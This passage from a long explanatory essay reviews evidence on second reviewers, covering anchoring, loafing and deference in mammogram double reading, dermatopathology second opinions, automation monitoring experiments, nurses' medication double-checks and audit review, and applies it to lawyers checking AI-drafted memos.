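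The same doubt applies to false alarms. An English first reader can flag a doubtful case knowing that an arbiter will dismiss it if it looks harmless. Every flag from a lone reader sends a woman for tests, so a lone reader might flag fewer than 4.76% of women. Double reading with arbitration would then reduce recalls by less than the English data suggest, and might not reduce them at all.

A better comparison would follow services as they change from one reader to two. The University of Warwick's *Patient Outcomes from Second Film-readers and Test Threshold Relaxation in Breast Screening* does this with medical records from before and after English services made the change. This comparison shows how readers behave in practice when they work alone, although other things, such as the equipment, may change in the same years.

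### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Pathologists disagree more often than radiologists do, at least on difficult tissue. In *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) studied 100 skin biopsies ranging from ordinary moles to invasive melanoma. Specialists in skin pathology placed each biopsy in one of five classes, from most harmless (I) to most advanced (V). The researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if its class matched the consensus of three experts.

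A single specialist was right 65.3% of the time. The researchers then combined the diagnoses of three specialists who had not seen each other's opinions, taking the class that at least two had chosen, or the middle one if all three differed. Accuracy rose to 69.2%, so the two extra specialists added about four correct diagnoses per hundred cases. When the later specialists could see the earlier diagnoses, accuracy was 69.9%. If every case had been equally hard and the errors unrelated, a majority of three would have been right at least 72% of the time.

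Second opinions improved accuracy in all five classes of lesion. The gain was also modest in the 45 cases where at least 30% of the first specialists had said they would want a second opinion. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases from each class, the set was harder than a laboratory's normal work. A laboratory that re-read every slide would probably find fewer errors per hundred.

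Studies of second opinions often report how many diagnoses changed. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which a multidisciplinary board changed the diagnosis for 43% of 70 breast cancer patients. A changed diagnosis does not prove that the first reader was wrong, although the board may well have been right more often than the original pathologists. Three blinded specialists did not all choose the same class in half of the skin cases they read. Replacing each specialist's diagnosis with that of an equally accurate specialist would change many diagnoses but leave accuracy at 65.3%.

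Even the experts' consensus could be wrong, and for the most ambiguous lesions only years of follow-up, or perhaps detailed genetic testing, could establish the correct diagnosis. Many of the disagreements also have little effect on the patient. For example, calling a class II lesion class I is unlikely to change the patient's care. But some serious errors remain even after repeated review. The experts put one of the 100 biopsies in class V, but when specialists read it in groups of three, each seeing the earlier opinions, 7 of the 16 groups put it in class III or lower. In two of those groups, all three specialists agreed on class III.

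## Does seeing the first opinion spoil the second?

The specialists who agreed on the wrong class could see earlier diagnoses, so some of their agreement may have been anchoring. Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) tested for this in a randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*. They asked 149 dermatopathologists (skin pathologists) to each diagnose a set of 18 biopsies. At least a year later they sent each specialist the same slides again, without mentioning the repeat. This time they included another specialist's diagnosis for a random selection of cases, and said that no earlier diagnosis was available for the rest.

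The included diagnoses were real, but the researchers chose each to be either more or less severe than the participant's own initial diagnosis. Across the 5,322 interpretations, participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe class as those who saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Participants who saw a less severe diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe class (1.19 to 1.59).

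The comparison with seeing no diagnosis matters because pathologists change some of their answers on a second reading anyway. If 20 diagnoses in 100 would have moved upward anyway, a relative risk of 1.52 means that about 30 in 100 did when pathologists saw a first diagnosis.

The participants were poor judges of their own susceptibility, so a firm can't find out whether its second reviewers lean on the first opinion just by asking them. Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022) reports that none of the participants thought earlier diagnoses influenced them greatly. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, 31% said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. This group was 1.29 times as likely to move up after seeing a more severe diagnosis, compared with 1.64 times for those who admitted to some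 influence. That difference could easily be chance, and the two groups were nearly identical for downward moves.

### Would the effect be as large in ordinary practice?

The trial exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the first diagnosis it showed participants always contradicted their own earlier one. Ordinary first opinions often match what the second reader would have said, and when they do, seeing them would not change the second opinion. The blinded readings that Kerr and colleagues collected imply that two specialists choose the same class about 63% of the time, even on a set of cases chosen to be difficult. Kerr, who also worked on the trial, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effects were large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. But Kerr adds that second opinions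 matter most in hard cases.

Other features of the trial probably made the effect look smaller. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) lists several that the researchers raised. Some participants may have kept notes from the first round and stuck to them, people may be more careful when they know they are in a study, and the participants were highly trained specialists with reason to trust their own judgement.

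The first diagnosis also came from a stranger. In The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*, Elmore says clinicians reported being more inclined to settle on a colleague's diagnosis when they know it, so as not to upset that person. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, a literature review, describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer specialists, in which those giving second opinions avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. These doctors may have formed a separate opinion and kept quiet about it, which looks the same from outside as being anchored by the first. Blinding helps with both problems, because doctors who don't know the first opinion can't deliberately leave out their disagreements with it.

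### Does the influence make diagnoses less accurate?

The trial's most worrying result is that participants abandoned correct diagnoses. Among participants who were right at first, seeing a more severe diagnosis made them nearly twice as likely to raise the severity of their own (relative risk 1.96), and seeing a less severe one made them 37% more likely to lower it, according to MDedge.

However, participants were always shown a diagnosis that differed from their own, so when they had been right, being swayed could only do harm. When they had been wrong, the other diagnosis was sometimes right, and being swayed could help. Elmore told The Medical Republic that knowing the first diagnosis "lowers the accuracy", but these results don't show whether it does so on balance with the mix of right and wrong first opinions that occurs in practice.

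The study by Kerr and colleagues is more informative about that, because nobody selected its first opinions to disagree with the second reader. As we saw, groups of three were about equally accurate whether or not the later specialists could see the earlier diagnoses. If the later specialists were swayed as much as those in the trial, the influence must have corrected about as many diagnoses as it spoiled. (The comparison is not perfect, since partly different pathologists did the blinded and unblinded readings.)

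Unblinded specialists did agree more often, though, and their agreement was slightly less reliable. All three chose the same class in 50% of blinded readings and 60% of unblinded ones. Among the groups that were wrong, the share that were unanimous rose from 19% to 30%. These figures imply that a unanimous diagnosis was wrong about 12% of the time when the specialists were blinded and 15% when they weren't. When unblinded, the third specialist was also more confident after agreeing with both predecessors, by 0.56 points on a six-point scale where nearly everyone answered four, five or six.

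A second reader who sees the first opinion can still catch many of its errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists mammograms on which a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI system, had already marked anything suspicious. The second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first had missed and overturned 193 of 394 false alarms. Their 38% catch rate is close to the 40% for blinded readers in Oslo, though the cases differ too much for a real comparison. The study had no blinded readers, so we don't know how many more cancers the radiologists would have found without seeing the first reader's marks.

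### English readers copied recalls but not clears

In screening, first readers find no sign of cancer in nearly every case. Cooper and colleagues used their records of more than a million women at 43 English centres to examine what second readers did after each type of verdict. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded to that decision and 33.0% if not. Seeing the recall seems to have prevented about one in seven disagreements.

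Seeing that the first reader had cleared a woman made no visible difference to the second reader's decision. For women attending their first screen, the researchers estimated that blinded second readers recalled 2.33% of those the first reader had cleared, and unblinded second readers recalled 2.32%. Across all the women, the rate works out at about 1.7% either way. The study had enough data to reveal a drop of one in seven. If seeing the first reader's decision to clear had also removed that share of these disagreements, the unblinded rate at first screens would have been about 2.0%, well below the range the researchers considered plausible (2.15% to 2.50%).

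So the data support half of Smith's account of alliterative errors. Second readers tend to repeat a first reader's overcall of a harmless spot, but the data show no sign that they are more likely to miss a cancer the first reader missed.

One likely reason is that the second reader learns very little from a clear, which they already expect because first readers clear about 95% of women. A recall is much more informative, since about 15% of the women recalled by the first reader had cancer, compared with under 1% of all women. A recall can also direct the second reader's attention to a particular place. Under NHS Breast Screening Programme guidance, readers enter the reason for assessment for a particular side, and all readers share that entry.

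Fear of blame may also contribute. A second reader who wrongly overrules a recall has dismissed a cancer that a colleague spotted, while one who wrongly agrees has only helped cause an unnecessary appointment. Elmore gave MDedge a similar explanation for why the pathologists shifted toward more severe diagnoses more readily than toward less severe ones, although the difference was small. The pathologists did follow less severe diagnoses too, perhaps because a less severe diagnosis on a difficult biopsy gives a second reader information that a "clear" result on a routine mammogram does not.

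When a second reader in England copies the first reader's recall, there is no disagreement to settle, and at most centres the woman goes straight for tests. When the readers disagree, arbiters send roughly four in five of the women back to routine screening, on these figures. Copying on the scale Cooper and colleagues found would therefore raise the final recall rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. The actual difference was close to that, with 4.16% of women recalled after unblinded reading and 3.96% after blinded reading. The extra recalls did not find noticeably more cancer.

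But blinding may not be the cause. Of the 43 centres, 14 nearly always blinded the second reader, 23 nearly always didn't, and six did some of each. First readers never see the second verdict, yet they too recalled more women when the second reader was unblinded (5.35%, against 5.09% when blinded). Perhaps the centres that blind have more experienced readers or serve different populations. First readers may also behave differently when they know a colleague will see their verdict.

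The six mixed centres showed a similar drop in recalls under blinding, which makes it less likely that differences between centres alone explain the drop. But cases there were not randomly assigned, because the first reader chose the blinding setting and the second could change it. Confounding could also have hidden some reluctance to overrule a first reader's decision to clear a case, if readers at unblinded centres are generally more inclined to recall.

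### Why blinding raised recalls in the Netherlands

A Dutch screening service switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month from July 2009 to July 2011, which avoided having to compare different centres. *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, by Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, analysed 84,927 of these screens. Sensitivity was 83.2% in the blinded months and 76.0% in the unblinded ones. Blinded readers recalled about five more women per thousand and found about one more cancer per thousand. The difference in cancers found could by itself be due to chance, but blinded reading was also followed by fewer interval cancers, which are cancers that come to light after a clear screen. Cooper and colleagues give the rates as 1.5 per thousand women after blinded reading and 2.1 after unblinded reading. They also note that the blinded months led to more needle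 biopsies of harmless tissue.

This differs from the English results, where blinding reduced recalls and left sensitivity about the same. Much of the difference comes from how each service handled disagreements. The table includes a Dutch exercise in which a third radiologist later reviewed the disputed cases and decided whom the service should have recalled.

| Service and rule | Second reader | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
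|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, disputes arbitrated | Blinded | 3.96% | 82.4% | 22.1% |
| | Unblinded | 4.16% | 82.6% | 20.6% |
| Netherlands, either reader can recall | Blinded | 3.4% | 83.2% | 22.3% |
| | Unblinded | 2.8% | 76.0% | 23.2% |
| Netherlands, disputes arbitrated afterwards | Blinded | 2.2% | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| | Unblinded | 2.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% |

(The English and Dutch sensitivities are not comparable with each other, because the English researchers followed women for three years and the Dutch for two.)

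The Dutch service recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged. Under that rule, a second reader who copies a recall changes nothing, because the woman would be recalled anyway, but one who copies a decision to clear her may prevent a recall and occasionally miss a cancer. In England, where an arbiter settles disagreements, copying a recall adds one that the arbiter might have stopped. The same tendency to agree can therefore lower the recall rate in the Netherlands and raise it in England. Once the Dutch disagreements went to a third radiologist, blinded reading produced slightly fewer recalls than unblinded reading, as in England. Blinded reading's advantage in sensitivity also shrank from about seven percentage points to about three, and Cooper and colleagues consider the remaining difference inconclusive.

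The rules don't explain everything, however. For unblinded reading to miss more cancers in the Netherlands, the second readers must have held back some recalls after seeing that a colleague had cleared the woman, unless the first readers had become more cautious. English readers showed no sign of holding back in this way. The Dutch effect appears to have been large, since the two radiologists disagreed about 19 women per thousand in the blinded months and only 8 in the unblinded ones. If first and second readers flagged equally many women when blinded, and first readers didn't change their habits from month to month, then the number of women flagged only by the second reader fell by about half, from nearly 10 per thousand to between 4 and 5.

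Dutch radiologists may have hesitated because a lone flag sent a woman to hospital against a colleague's judgement, whereas an English reader's lone flag only sends the images to an arbiter. They may also have talked each other out of some recalls if they still discussed their disagreements in the unblinded months, as the two radiologists did in the earlier Dutch series. Or blinded readers might have worked harder. The monthly comparison can't separate these explanations, but it is still the best evidence here that a working service finds more cancers when the second reader can't see the first opinion.

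The analogy suggests that a firm checking AI-drafted memos should first look at how it handles flags. If the firm fixes whatever either lawyer flags, the danger is that the senior lawyer will flag nothing because the junior found nothing. If a third lawyer settles disputes, the senior may also endorse a mistaken correction, which the third lawyer would then never see. Hiding the junior's review from the senior should help in both cases, but probably more in the first.

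Limited use of a third reader may also keep most of the benefit of blinding without the extra recalls. Klompenhouwer and colleagues calculated the effect of having a third radiologist settle disputes only when the reader who flagged the woman had marked the finding as low suspicion. Blinded reading would then have recalled 2.8% of women, the same as unblinded reading without arbitration, but its sensitivity would have been 81.2% rather than 76.0%.

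### Readers defer to their seniors

Second readers give some first opinions more weight than others. De Vries and colleagues studied 83,265 mammograms from the north-east of Scotland, where second readers can choose to see the first reader's opinion. They measured agreement between each pair of readers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was the more experienced of the two. The correlation between agreement and the second reader's advantage in experience was −0.395.

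In the Scottish data, four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test agreed with the same partners to a significantly different degree depending on whether they read first or second. A difference in skill alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because two readers who judge independently should agree equally often whichever of them goes first. The service did not record who had looked at the first opinion, so the evidence of influence is indirect, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

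A firm could use the same test on its own reviewers, by swapping the order for a sample of outputs and checking whether agreement changes. The usual order in a law firm, with the junior lawyer first, is at least the better one on this evidence. A senior lawyer is less likely to defer to a junior than the reverse. (Audit reviewers are usually senior to the people whose work they check too, but the preparer's conclusions can still sway them.)

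De Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's agreement and its recall or cancer detection rates, and they report no adverse effect on the service. This is only mildly reassuring. The study included 712 cancers and 81 pairs of readers, or about nine cancers per pair, so detection rates varied by chance alone from none to 31 per thousand women. The researchers also had no data on interval cancers, which accounted for much of the harm in the Dutch comparison. They acknowledge that a link may exist.

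### Reasons to show the first opinion

Despite these results, most dermatopathologists in Elmore and colleagues' trial wanted to see the first diagnosis, and they have some good reasons. Healio reports the share as 85%, while MDedge reports it as just over 60%.

The first opinion is evidence from a competent colleague who has looked at the case, so a second reader who ignores it discards information. If the first reader is much better than the second, deferring will usually make the second reader's verdict more accurate. But the service then pays for two opinions and gets little more information than one would provide. It would usually do better to collect the two verdicts separately and have somebody weigh them, as long as it has the resources to resolve disagreements.

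A first report may contain facts as well as a diagnosis. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told MDedge that it sometimes includes critical information that the second pathologist needs, and that whether to read it should depend on the case. This is a fair objection to withholding the whole report, but it doesn't justify showing the diagnosis, because a laboratory could pass on the patient's history and test results without it. Separating the two would be harder when the first pathologist's most useful contribution is an observation such as "note the cells at the left edge", which helps the second pathologist find something but can also reveal some of what the first one thought.

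Novices can learn from seeing an expert's opinion. For this reason, De Vries and colleagues suggest having newly qualified readers start as second readers who can see the first opinion, but they warn that less independent evaluation may mean fewer cancers are found. A service that does this should probably count those cases as having had one full reading, with the second serving as training. The novice could learn just as much, and maybe more, by giving their own opinion before seeing the expert's.

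Agreement between readers also reduces the arbiter's work. In Scotland, a pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per thousand to the arbiter than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. That is a real saving if the pair agrees because both readers are good. If one reader is copying the other, the arbiter has fewer cases because the copying hides disagreements.

### Deciding before looking

The obvious compromise is for the second reader to form an opinion before looking at the colleague's. Elmore told MDedge that second pathologists should examine the specimen without the first report "at least initially". Kerr and colleagues propose a blinded review, followed by a discussion if the two disagree. Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a dermatopathologist in Perth, told The Medical Republic that pathologists there already look at the first opinion only after making their own diagnosis. They still want to know the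 first opinion so they can be clear about any difference that would affect treatment.

Waiting to look at the first opinion may not be enough to keep the second independent. Most of the pathologists whom Kerr and colleagues surveyed said that, as consultants, they read the first opinion after viewing the slides but before finalising their own diagnosis. At that stage, the first opinion can still change a tentative class III to class II. The Scottish readers also started out blinded, but more senior colleagues still seem to have influenced them. In the earlier Dutch film series, Duijm and colleagues admitted that the first report might have affected second readers despite their efforts not to look too soon. Duijm and colleagues expected digital screening to replace this custom with proper blinding and an automatic record of each reader's score.

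In a stricter version, the software would hide the first opinion until the second reader has entered a verdict, and would keep that verdict on file even if the reader later changed it. The second reader could still benefit from the first opinion, and the service could check over time whether the changes were improvements.

None of these studies tested the strict version directly. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers to see the first opinion from the start, only after recording their own, or never, and then compare the accuracy of their final verdicts. A Dutch study of a related question came fairly close. Radiographers in the Netherlands attach warnings to suspicious mammograms, but nobody knew the best moment to show them to radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *Do warning signals boost breast radiologists' performance?* describes how Geertse and colleagues therefore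 compared radiologists who were blinded to the warnings with radiologists who weren't.

Until someone runs such a trial, the case for recording a verdict first rests on two weaker arguments. The recorded verdict is as independent as a blinded one, so the Dutch results should apply to it. And a reader who then sees the other opinion has at least as much information as an unblinded reader. The method could still fail if readers defended their first answer out of pride, or answered carelessly because they knew they could revise it.

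How much work a blind second review adds depends mainly on how often the reviewers disagree. Blinded English readers disagreed about 3.6% of mammograms, so briefly discussing each dispute would add little work. Two blinded specialists would disagree about more than a third of the difficult skin biopsies. AI-drafted memos may well be closer to the biopsies, since two lawyers can object to different things in the same six pages. Blind review also has the drawback, mentioned earlier, that the senior lawyer starts from the uncorrected draft. A firm might reasonably use it only for its most consequential memos, plus a random sample of the others to see how often the senior lawyer finds something new.

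## Do people check less carefully when someone else checks too?

A second reviewer who can't see the first reviewer's decision can still loaf, meaning check less carefully because someone else is checking too. To measure loafing separately from anchoring, researchers need people who know that a colleague is doing the same job but never see what the colleague decided. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have run a series of such experiments, in which people check a machine's work.

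### Two people checking one machine

An earlier American study, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka 2000), had already cast doubt on the value of a second person. It compared two-person crews with people working alone, all of whom had an automated aid that sometimes failed. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the aid didn't flag, and just as likely to follow the aid when other information contradicted it. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing unflagged problems. The study did not measure how much each crew member checked. They may have loafed, talked each other into the same mistakes, or just found the same problems hard to spot.

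Cymek and colleagues therefore recorded every check. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. While they ordered chemicals and exchanged coolant, an automated system reported the state of one reaction chamber after another and its proposed action. To verify a report, a participant had to open two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure, and had five seconds to start. The researchers told some participants that they alone were responsible for monitoring the system. They introduced each of the others to a partner who would monitor the same chambers from the next desk, behind a partition, and said that only the pair's joint performance would count. Partners could not talk or see each other's checks, so neither could rely on the other's judgment of a report.

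People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports, while people with a partner fully checked 85. The gap grew during the session because people working alone began to check slightly more and people with a partner slightly less. Both groups reported similar motivation, so a firm probably couldn't detect this loss of effort by asking its reviewers.

If we count a report as checked when either partner checked it, the pairs checked 125 reports, not significantly more than the 112 for one person (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person. They may be right, but the result is also compatible with a useful second check. A lone participant left about 32 reports unchecked and a pair left 19, which is 40% fewer, and a study of 36 people could easily fail to confirm a real difference of that size. Still, if two people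 had each checked as many reports as a lone participant, independently of each other, they would have left only about 7 unchecked.

Having a partner lowered the share of reports each person checked from 78% to 59%. This 19-point drop is slightly larger than the 15 points Sagan assumed for guards. By the earlier arithmetic, two independent checkers would still do better than one working alone as long as each checked more than about 53% of reports.

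The automated system never failed, so the experiment measured how much participants checked, not how many errors they caught. They knew the system might fail, but those who skipped a check never missed an error.

### Does individual feedback restore the effort?

Cymek's next study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. Participants with a partner found 25% fewer of them than participants working alone, and the pair together found no more than one person working alone. A 25% drop would lower a 70% catch rate to 52.5%, enough to cancel the second reviewer's benefit in the earlier example where errors correlate at 0.4.

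Some participants with partners expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did outperform one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had earlier tested the same remedy on 46 participants in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, and those who expected individual feedback also loafed less.

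This is encouraging because the remedy requires few resources, and people changed how they worked just because they expected feedback. That expectation would presumably fade if the feedback never came.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios in airline-style cockpits where the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they did. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

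The results may differ because professional pilots already feel answerable for a flight, while students in a simulated chemical plant have little reason to feel that way until someone tells them they will be scored. If so, individual feedback would help most where reviewers have no personal record. English mammogram readers, who already receive yearly figures on their own performance, should loaf less than lawyers whose firm judges only the final memo.

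### When one check follows another

In the chemical plant, both partners worked at the same time, but in a review chain one person checks after another. The closest test of a chain is a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later paper from the Berlin group, reports that the second checkers checked less and less often when they could see the first checker's results and learned that these were almost free of errors. They also missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the job alone.

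When Cymek and Manzey hid the first checker's results, the second checkers did not reduce their effort. Even when checkers did reduce their effort, two caught more defects than one.

Blinding may therefore do more than prevent anchoring. The blinded second checkers seem not to have loafed, even though they knew that somebody had already checked the products. The partners in the chemical plant, by contrast, loafed without seeing any results. Perhaps the last person in a sequence feels more responsible because nobody will catch what they miss, while two people working side by side can each hope that the other is paying attention.

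Checking less carefully after a reliable colleague becomes dangerous if the colleague's work gets worse and the second checker no longer looks closely enough to notice. A senior lawyer who has approved fifty good memos from a junior may well skim the fifty-first, even if the junior wrote it in a hurry.

*Lean back or lean in?* tested whether people also loaf when the first checker is a robot. Over about 90 minutes, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that the students moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record where they looked. About half the students worked alone. The researchers told the others that a robot had already inspected their boards, and showed them its marks around the defects. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had planned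 the marks themselves. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the session but left out five in the last quarter.

Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average and missed about 15%, while students working with the robot found 3.3 and missed 34%. Yet both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each picture, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that the students with the robot kept moving the window across the board but paid less attention to what it showed.

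If that is right, a firm that gives its reviewers individual feedback should base it on the errors each reviewer finds. It would be easier to log whether a lawyer opened every source cited in an AI-drafted memo, but a similar log in the circuit-board experiment would have shown no difference between the groups.

However, the evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The test statistic (Z = −1.83) would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test. Something other than loafing could also explain the result. The students could see the robot's marks, so they may have treated an unmarked board as cleared by the robot, which would be automation bias. They also had nothing new to find on the first 240 boards, and people easily overlook rare errors. A third group that knew about the robot but couldn't see its marks would have helped separate these explanations.

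The students still found about two thirds of the defects that the robot missed. Together, they and the robot caught about 94 of the 96 defects in the session, assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place. Students working alone caught about 80%.

### Nurses double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the medicine with the prescription and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second part of the answer, such as the drug or the dose.

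It is unclear whether double-checking prevents medication errors. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third only measured how often nurses double-checked as required. In a randomised simulation included in the review, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who had to double-check noticed the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs in the single-checking group. Double-checking seems to have worked better than single-checking, but most pairs in both groups missed the errors.

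*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older hospital comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

The most detailed field evidence comes from an Australian children's hospital, where trained observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses made an independent check for only 1.0% of those doses. They made a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%.

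Where hospital policy required a double-check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they did one and 71 when they didn't. These rates are high because the observers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so double-checking may have reduced errors moderately or not at all. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes.

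We can learn almost nothing about independent checks from these results, since the nurses made only 36 of them. The results also don't show which nurse was at fault. The second nurse may have caught almost no mistakes, or the first may have prepared medicines less carefully because a check was coming, so that the second nurse's catches only made up for the extra mistakes.

For the other 1,577 doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to double-check, and they did so for 416. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for these optional checks. A nurse who asks for help probably has a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something specific to check. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't multitasking, and calmer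 conditions alone could reduce errors. If the doubt explains the lower error rate, a junior lawyer who tells the senior "I'm not sure about the notice period" may get a better second reading than one who just forwards the memo for its routine check.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies to find out why nurses skip or shorten the second check. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads and the difficulty of finding a second nurse. Some junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. Nurses were also more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in their colleagues. This fits the finding from Berlin, where second checkers were less careful once they learned that the first checker was reliable.

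At one British children's hospital, nurses followed 11 of the 15 steps in the double-checking procedure at least 90% of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation, which takes more thought than most of the other steps, in fewer than a third of cases. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with hospital staff, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. They checked the dosage more often than any other item, but only 48% of the time.

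Loafing probably explains some of this behaviour, but the hospital studies can't show how much. A nurse who knows the first nurse's result before checking may anchor on it, and a nurse with too many patients may skip a calculation for lack of time. Zhao and colleagues mostly blame working conditions.

### Does this apply to experienced professionals?

Laboratory findings about attention do not always hold for professionals at work. In many experiments, people searching for rare targets start to miss more of them after about half an hour, an effect called the vigilance decrement. English mammogram readers typically work through batches of about 35 women. If both readers go through a batch in the same order, they might both be tired when they reach the same women and miss the same cancers. Having the second reader start from the other end should then make their errors less correlated.

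Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this idea in a randomised trial called CO-OPS, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers detected cancer in 0.87% of women when they used the same order and 0.88% when they used opposite orders, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). The rates of recall and disagreement hardly changed either. Changing the order also made no difference to detection at the 16 centres whose systems hid the first reader's opinion from the second.

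The likely reason is that there was little fatigue to counteract. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used three years of follow-up data from the trial and found no fall in sensitivity as readers worked through up to 200 cases without a long break. Over those cases, average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women readers wanted to recall from 4.7% to 3.2%. The same paper cites a Norwegian study in which radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases, so the English result may not hold everywhere.

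Every reader in both CO-OPS groups had a colleague reading the same images, so the study did not test loafing. But it does show that predictions from a large body of laboratory research can be wrong about what professionals do. The mammogram readers set their own pace, chose when to take breaks and had good reasons to care about the result. The students in Berlin had only seconds to decide whether to check in the chemical-plant task, and none of the responsibility of running a real plant.

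Screening data also limit how much radiologists could be loafing. In the later Dutch series, first readers found 616 of the 866 cancers that researchers eventually knew about, and both readers together found 698. If having a colleague made first readers find 25% fewer cancers, as in Cymek's 2018 study, a lone reader would have found about 821. Loafing on that scale is hard to believe, because the lone reader would have had to find nearly three quarters of the cancers that both readers missed, many of which were probably not visible on the mammogram. However, with a loss of only 12%, a lone reader would have found as many cancers as the pair did, and the Dutch data can't rule that out. A direct test would randomly assign radiologists to read some batches alone and others with a colleague.

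Laboratory studies could also understate loafing, because participants know that researchers are watching them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, one of the researchers behind the circuit-board study says the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in longer shifts, when the work is routine and people get little monitoring or feedback. Cymek wants tests with skilled workers in real workplaces. Lawyers who check AI-drafted memos every day, and seldom learn which ones were wrong, may be closer to the conditions of those longer shifts than mammogram readers are.

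## What does review by managers and partners catch in audits?

An audit manager reviews a finished argument, as a lawyer does when checking an AI-drafted memo. A colleague has already chosen the evidence and interpreted it, and the manager has to judge whether that interpretation is right, mostly by reading the colleague's own account.

### How a finished file can persuade

*The Audit Review Process* (Rich, Solomon and Trotman, 1997) treats review as a form of persuasion. Preparers want their file to pass with few questions, so they write it to convince the reviewer. Reviewers know this and have to decide how much to discount what they read.

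A preparer can mislead a reviewer without writing anything false. *The Effect of Audit Seniors' Decisions on Working Paper Documentation and on Partners' Decisions* (Ricchiute, 1999) found that seniors tended to document evidence that fitted a decision they had already made, and that this affected partners' decisions. Suppose a senior believes a struggling customer will pay a large bill. The working paper may describe the customer's long record of prompt payment and leave out a recent request for more time. A manager who checks every statement in the working paper will find no errors. The lawyers in the earlier example have the same problem, because nothing in the memo points to the judgment it omits.

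Preparers also tailor their files to the person who will review them. According to *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010), the number of errors a reviewer finds depends partly on which types of error the preparer has emphasised in the file and on whether the reviewer notices this tactic.

Reviewers don't always notice when a file is weak. Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2009), in *The Effects of Audit Review Format on Review Team Judgments*, paired preparers with reviewers and varied whether the preparers expected a review in person or remotely by computer. Under remote review, reviewers generally received more poor documentation. They often failed to recognise and compensate for it, and their own judgements suffered.

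### How many planted errors do reviewers find?

To measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, researchers plant errors in a set of working papers and ask auditors to review the papers. Unlike a screening service, the researchers know exactly how many errors there were to find.

In the experiments Gold and colleagues summarise, reviewers rarely find more than 50% of the planted errors, even in highly simplified files. In somewhat more realistic files, they find fewer than half. The best result Gold and colleagues cite is 75%, for reviewers who specialised in the client's industry and were looking for errors common in that industry.

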